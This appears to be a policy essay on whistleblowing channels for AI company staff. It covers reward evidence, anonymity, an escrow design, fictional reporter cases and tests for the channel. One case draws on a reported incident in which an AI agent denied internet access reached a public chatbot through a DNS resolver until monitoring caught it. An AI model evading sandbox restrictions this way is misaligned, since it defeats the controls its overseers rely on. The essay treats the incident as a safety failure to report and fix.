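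Cases rose by nearly 60% while confidence did not rise, as Ercole's model would lead us to expect. This doesn't confirm the model, because the national totals don't include how many concerns the trusts upheld or how many colleagues gave evidence. Only about a fifth of cases involved patient safety, and many of the others were about colleagues' behaviour. Cases may also have risen because more staff had heard of the guardians.

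About one in ten people who went to a guardian did so anonymously, compared with more than half of those who used corporate hotlines. Perhaps staff are more willing to give their name to someone they can meet, or people who want to stay anonymous may avoid guardians. An AI developer that appoints a guardian should therefore keep its anonymous line as well.

Ercole wants every trust to publish what it did with each report and whether the problem later proved real. Ercole argues that national totals have little deterrent effect because nobody can see from them how their own trust behaved. The same is true of AI developers. But small yearly totals can expose reporters, so a developer could publish how many reports it investigated and upheld over several years.

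### What might persuade more people to report

Companies and regulators have five main ways to encourage reports, and the evidence for them varies greatly in quality.

| Measure | Main evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | A 2023 review found that people reported more wrongdoing when offered money | Experiments |
| Replies to the reporter | Many whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act | Case studies |
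| Free legal advice | Most people who contacted Psst wanted a lawyer straight away | Evidence of demand only |
| Training and publicity | The SEC's programme started slowly, possibly because few people knew of it | Correlation |
| Visible results | Ercole's model; press disclosures that led to official action | Theory and case studies |

Hard garbling also has an experiment behind it, but it increased "yes" answers in a survey, not detailed reports.

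Wallmeier's review of rewards is the strongest evidence in the table. Beri and Baker cite it when they recommend giving AI whistleblowers a share of any fine. They note that experiments have produced conflicting results on whether money weakens people's moral motives. But the pharmaceutical whistleblowers could earn 15–25% of what the government recovered and still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons for reporting, so financial rewards and moral motives can coexist. Financial motives were present in 27% of Beri and Baker's own cases. This is weak evidence about how well rewards work, because only four of the 30 cases involved a legal process that could have paid the whistleblower.

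Rewards would have to be large to matter to AI staff. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000 per violation. Beri and Baker suggest raising the percentage for AI, but it has to stay below 100%, or a company and an employee could profit by breaking the law together and splitting the reward. A share of a fine also gives staff little reason to report near misses, which usually lead to no fine.

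Rewards attract false reports as well. Beri and Baker argue that these do little harm if the office rejects them reliably, since a company that obeys the law still has nothing to fear. But false reports take up staff time and could delay the response to a genuine warning about a model's escape. An office that pays rewards needs enough technical staff to pick out the urgent reports quickly.

The evidence that prompt replies encourage reporting is weaker, but they take little effort. The channel's staff should confirm that they have received a report, say when they will write again, and eventually explain what they checked. "We reviewed the test logs and closed the network route" gives the reporter a reason to come back with the next problem, which "The matter is closed" does not. If an explanation would reveal confidential information about someone else, staff can at least say whether anyone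 investigated.

Legal advice may reduce the number of reports, because a lawyer will sometimes tell a client to wait or stop gathering evidence. It is still worth offering because it can prevent someone from losing legal protection through a simple mistake. Training everyone also means that nobody has to draw attention to herself by asking how to report.

The results people see can also discourage them from reporting, because dismissals reach the newspapers while most hazards fixed after an internal report never do. Sayidali and colleagues discuss the safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026. They argue that such a firing serves as a warning to everyone still at the company, because hardly anyone could prove it was retaliation. A developer could counter this by regularly telling all its staff, in general terms and after a delay, about problems it has fixed because of a report.

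Developers could test several of these measures cheaply. For example, a company could train a random half of its teams in January and the rest in July, then compare how many reports each half made from January to July. With only a few AI incident reports a year, one company would learn little, so several would need to run the same trial and combine their results.

### When reports increase

The number of reports depends on how many people see a problem and what share of them report it. Suppose an AI company receives 20 reports one year and 36 the next. If 200 employees saw a problem each year, the share who reported rose from 10% to 18%, which suggests more trust. If the number who saw a problem rose from 200 to 360, the share stayed at 10% and the company has become more dangerous.

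An anonymous survey, preferably with hard garbling, can estimate how many people saw a problem. Logs and outside audits provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak.

| Sign | If trust is growing | If problems are growing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reporters who give their name | Rises | Stays the same or falls |
| Time between the event and the report | Gets shorter | Changes little |
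| Subject of reports | More near misses and people's own mistakes | More incidents that did harm |
| Staff who go to the press or a regulator | Fewer | More |

None of these signs is conclusive. Press reports may fall because a company has frightened its staff, near misses may rise because a new model keeps testing the limits of its environment, and both can be true at once.

The share of reports that a company upholds is particularly easy to misread. If a company upholds 9 of 20 reports one year and 14 of 40 the next, the rate falls from 45% to 35%, even though it confirmed five more problems than the year before. A falling rate can be a good sign, because people who trust a channel will also report concerns they are less sure about. A company can also change the rate by redefining what counts as a report or as upheld. An outside reviewer should therefore re-examine a random sample of closed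 cases, including those that the company classed as business decisions.

Whoever publishes the figures should count the people reporting and the separate events, as well as the messages. In a count of messages alone, two people could account for more than half the total, as happened at the SEC.

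## Three reports followed through one channel

No organisation appears to run a channel that combines legal advice, urgent warnings, near-miss reports and an escrow for AI staff. The example below illustrates how these services would work together in a fictional channel run by a non-profit. The developer and the three reporters are also fictional.

### Four routes and a rule for choosing

The non-profit has one website, open to staff and contractors at every developer. It leads to four routes with separate staff and files, so that a break-in on one doesn't expose the others.

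| Route | Who reads the report | Where it goes | What the channel keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice line | The reporter's own lawyer | Nowhere, unless she agrees | Nothing; the lawyer keeps a privileged file |
| Urgent danger | A duty officer, day or night | To the developer as a warning without the source, then to a regulator | The warning and the time of the call |
| Near miss | One analyst | To every developer as a de-identified alert | The alert, but no name |
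| Escrow (optional) | Nobody, until enough reports match | To a lawyer, who contacts each depositor | Encrypted reports, split among five holders |

The website asks up to three questions, and the answers stay on the reporter's device.

1. Could someone be seriously hurt, or a model escape, within the next month? If so, she goes to the duty officer, whatever her other answers would be.
2. Would a log or a document settle whether she is right? If so, she shouldn't wait for a match. She takes a hazard to the near-miss analysts, and an accusation to a lawyer on the advice line.
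3. Would her concern mean much more if people on other teams shared it? If so, the website offers her the escrow.

Anyone who answers "no" to all three, or isn't sure, starts with the advice line.

The second question keeps most reports out of the escrow. Another witness helps a lot when the only evidence is someone's word, but adds little when a server log can prove the claim. The log may also be gone by the time the other witness comes forward.

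### A model under test reaches the internet

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a real event of this kind. On 20 September, an agent was working on a training task that involved searching for information. It wasn't supposed to have internet access, but it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring detected the activity within 15 minutes, a person began to review the alert three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

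OpenAI published a technical report on the event within five days, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). The example below borrows only the technical details. OpenAI's own monitoring detected the real event, and the example isn't meant to imply that an employee reported it or tried to.

Suppose the same thing happens at a developer with 4,000 staff. Twelve people see the alert. Engineers close the route that afternoon, nobody outside the company is harmed, and the team's head decides not to publish anything. Nadia, one of the twelve, thinks other developers probably have the same gap.

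Nadia may not need an outside channel. Under OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, any employee can flag a case of a model misbehaving. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership. Nadia would risk fairly little by using a process like this, because she is reporting a model's behaviour and 12 people already know about it. But the safety team would learn her name, and so would the executives if she appealed. Suppose, however, that her employer has no such process.

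| Day | What happens | Who knows that Nadia reported | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Using her own phone, she answers "no" to the urgent question, because the route is closed, and writes to the near-miss analysts | One analyst | Nothing |
| 4 | The analyst calls her and asks which details all 12 people knew | The same analyst | Nothing |
| 5 | The analyst leaves out the questions the model sent, which only four people saw, gives Nadia a dated receipt and deletes her name | The analyst, from memory; the files no longer show it | Nothing |
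| 30 | In its monthly batch, the channel advises every developer to check whether models under test can send messages out through DNS | The same | Someone, somewhere, may have reported this weakness |

If her employer decides that one of the 12 must have reported, and has no other clues, there is about an 8% chance that it was Nadia. The employer also can't be sure that the alert is about its own test, because OpenAI has published a very similar case.

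An escrow would be the wrong place for this report. If each of the 11 other witnesses has a 10% chance of depositing a report, the chance of a match is 69%. At the 3% that Callisto's figures suggest, it is only 28%. A match would add no proof beyond what is already in the logs, and while the report was held in escrow, other developers would keep running tests with the same gap.

Suppose that on day 10 Nadia discovers a second group of servers that still has the open route. Her answer to the urgent question is now "yes", and she writes to the duty officer, who phones the developer that day. The call is riskier for her because fewer people know about the second group. She should tell the officer how many do, so that the warning can cover all the company's test environments.

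The near-miss page also has to warn her that SB 53 doesn't protect reports to a non-profit, and tell her that she can send the same report to a state agency if the open route broke the company's safety framework.

### A safety statement that two people think is false

The developer states in its published report on its newest model that it completed all its biological weapons tests before release. Owen ran those tests with a colleague, Ruth, and the logs show that two of them finished nine days after release. Neither test found a problem, so he answers "no" to the urgent question. But the logs and the published report together would settle whether the statement is false, and he is accusing whoever approved it, so the website sends him to a lawyer.

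So far, only the lawyer knows what Owen thinks. She starts with the wording. "Completed all its tests" is a claim about dates, which an investigator can check, whereas "tested thoroughly" would be a matter of opinion. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption might apply here, since somebody may simply have copied an old schedule. Owen doesn't have to rule this out, because reasonable cause to suspect a violation is enough.

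The lawyer tells him to write down what the logs show and where the company keeps them, instead of copying them. She also asks him to record his pay, current projects and last appraisal, so that they can show any later changes. With his agreement, she sends his account to the Attorney General. He can withhold his name, but that makes it harder for officials to question him. Her dated file would still prove that he had reported before any dismissal, though he would also have to show that the company knew or suspected he had reported.

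The developer finds out when officials ask for its records. If they ask about six models, each tested by a different pair of people, the complaint could have come from any of 12 people. This protects Owen less than it seems, because the executives can work out which statement is false and will think of him and Ruth first. Ruth may be suspected although she has done nothing. Owen should assume that the company will identify him, and settle how he would pay his rent and legal bills before the letter goes out.

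The escrow could do little for him. Only Ruth could match his report, so his chance of a match is 10%, and a match would expose the two people the company would suspect anyway. He might learn that Ruth was willing to join him, which would be a comfort. But the Attorney General can get the logs without her help, so he has no good reason to wait for a match.

### Pressure on evaluators

Leila tests models for dangerous abilities. Before each of the last two launches, her manager asked her whether a finding needed to sound so alarming. He has never told her to change anything. Nobody is in immediate danger and no document records what he said, but the remarks would look much worse if evaluators on other teams had heard the same. The website offers her the escrow.

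If she reported this directly, she would probably achieve nothing and be identified. An investigator would have to ask the manager about two private conversations, and the manager would know at once who had described them. He could also say, perhaps truthfully, that he was only editing her prose.

She deposits an account with a threshold of three. For suspicions, the escrow compares only the developer, the half-year in which the concern arose, and the kind of concern, chosen from a list. The matching rule for incidents, which requires the same developer and two other matching answers, would not work because evaluators on other teams would name different models, tests and managers. The broader categories will produce some accidental matches, but that risk is tolerable when the suspicion is about a pattern across teams and a lawyer reads the reports before anyone else.

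If 30 other evaluators have had similar conversations and each has a 10% chance of depositing, the chance of reaching her threshold is 82%. If each has a 3% chance of depositing, the chance of reaching it falls to 23%, so she might prefer a threshold of two, which would raise it to 60%.

For now, the five holders know that a registered person deposited something, and when, but none of them can read it. A second report arrives in month four and a third in month seven, both from people who also chose a threshold of three. The holders then combine their pieces, and a lawyer learns the three reporters' names and reads their accounts, while the developer still doesn't know about the reports.

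The lawyer contacts each depositor separately. According to TIME, Psst puts two people in touch only if both consent, and this channel should do the same. The lawyer also asks each depositor how they know what they reported, in case the three share a source. They have three different managers, all of whom answer to the same director.

With everyone's consent, she writes to the board's safety committee that evaluators on at least three teams have described pressure to soften findings before launches. She doesn't quote the remarks, because each manager would remember whom he said them to. The committee learns of a possible pattern without learning who reported it. It can have outsiders interview the whole department, or run a garbled survey. Before the depositors agree to the letter, the lawyer has to warn them that the law may not protect a complaint about pressure if no rule has been broken.

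If nothing had matched after a year, Leila's device would have asked her whether to keep the report in the escrow, withdraw it or talk to a lawyer.

### The same reports at a firm with 40 staff

At the median rate for corporate hotlines, a developer with 4,000 staff would receive 64 reports a year, and a firm with 40 would receive fewer than one. The smaller firm would have too few reports to keep experienced staff busy, and people would talk about any report it did receive. Small firms should therefore share a channel, as the members of CIRAS do on British railways.

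Nadia's safety depends on how many people saw the alert, not on how many work for the company. She would be no easier to identify at the small firm if 12 people there had seen it, but a firm of 40 would rarely have 12 people following one test. If only three did, including Nadia and her manager, he would know that he didn't report it and would have two suspects. In that case, the analyst should hold the alert until another developer reports something similar, or send it out as routine advice that cites OpenAI's published case. The rule for urgent danger stays the same, though Nadia would have to accept that her manager will probably guess she made the report.

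Owen's route doesn't change either, and he had little anonymity to lose. His legal position may be worse. SB 53's ban on false statements applies to small developers too, but only if they have trained a model above the law's computing threshold. If Owen's firm hasn't, SB 53 doesn't cover it, and his lawyer would have to look for an investor or customer whom the statement had deceived. The founder may also have approved the statement, which would leave Owen nobody inside the firm to appeal to.

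If Leila's firm has only five other evaluators, her chance of reaching a threshold of three falls from 82% to 8%, and a letter about "evaluators" would point to six people. The escrow could match reports from several small firms and publish a general finding that evaluators at some of them feel pressure. This might help the field, but it wouldn't help Leila with her manager. She would do better to take her worry to the advice line and start keeping dated notes.

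### Tests with pass marks

A reporting channel can look complete on paper and still not work when someone tries to use it. For *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes (2018) sent four invented inquiries about false accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination to the hotlines of nearly 250 companies. A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a dead link or a disconnected phone line. Two supposedly anonymous hotlines did not protect anonymity. An employee at one used caller ID to ring him back, and the other accepted emails only from company accounts. Still, more than 90% of companies replied within two weeks, not counting automatic replies.

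A builder could run similar tests before opening the channel and repeat them every year. The pass marks below are starting points, not established standards.

| Test | How to run it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Test reports | Volunteers send 60 invented reports, 15 by each route, some at night and at weekends | All 60 arrive, and none requires a name or a work account |
| First reply from a person | Time the replies to the same 60 reports | One hour for urgent danger, one working day for advice, five for near misses, and two after a match in the escrow |
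| Naming the author | An outside team tries to pick each author from 12 suspects | No more than 9 right out of 60 |
| Deposits never matched | Count them two years after deposit | No more than 70%; above 85%, redesign or close the escrow |
| Retaliation | Ask every reporter after 6 and 12 months | At least 80% answer, and fewer than 5% of those describe retaliation |

Sixty test reports are enough to reveal a serious fault, because a channel that loses one report in 20 has only about a 5% chance of delivering all of them. The staff should know that tests happen but not which reports are tests. The organiser must step in before a duty officer phones a real developer about an invented danger.

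The organiser should also follow each test report until the staff close it, because a prompt reply doesn't prove that anyone investigated. Soltes quotes a manager at the security company ADT, which received more than seven hotline calls over two years about one theft scheme before anyone looked into it. The scheme cost the company more than $100,000, and the manager thought acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

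For the naming test, the outside team should get whatever a developer would eventually see, such as the alert, the regulator's request or the letter to the board. It should also get what an employer already has, including access logs and old messages from all 12 suspects, and be free to use the best language models. By guessing alone, the team would correctly name about 5 of the 60 authors, and 10 or more only about 3% of the time. A channel that exposed a quarter of its authors would have about a 5% chance of passing. If the team names too many authors, the builder should check which details identified them before assuming it was their writing style.

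The limits for unmatched deposits are based on Ayres and Unkovic's simulation and Callisto's better year. An escrow that matches a smaller share of its deposits than Callisto is mostly storing reports that nobody will read. The holders can count deposits and releases without opening any reports, but they should publish one total for all developers.

The retaliation checks need to come late because a lost promotion may not show until the next annual review. OpenAI's check after 30 to 45 days would catch a sudden dismissal but not a slow one. Reporters should be asked about pay, appraisals, projects and references as well as dismissal. The pass mark of 5% is a third of the rate in the 2010 survey of US federal employees.

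People who have lost their jobs may be the hardest to reach. Suppose 32 of a channel's 40 reporters answer, and one describes retaliation. The rate among those who answered is 3%, but if all eight who didn't answer also suffered retaliation, the rate among all 40 would be 23%. The channel should publish both figures. Developers can look for problems earlier by rehearsing. Mitratech's *2026 State of Ethics Hotlines Report* (2026) recommends regular simulations in which managers handle a sensitive report, to check that they protect the reporter's anonymity and career.

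These checks are harder on the near-miss route because the analyst has deleted Nadia's name and can't write to her. Her receipt should therefore carry a random code, and reminders on her own phone after 6 and 12 months should prompt her to log in with the code and answer the questions.
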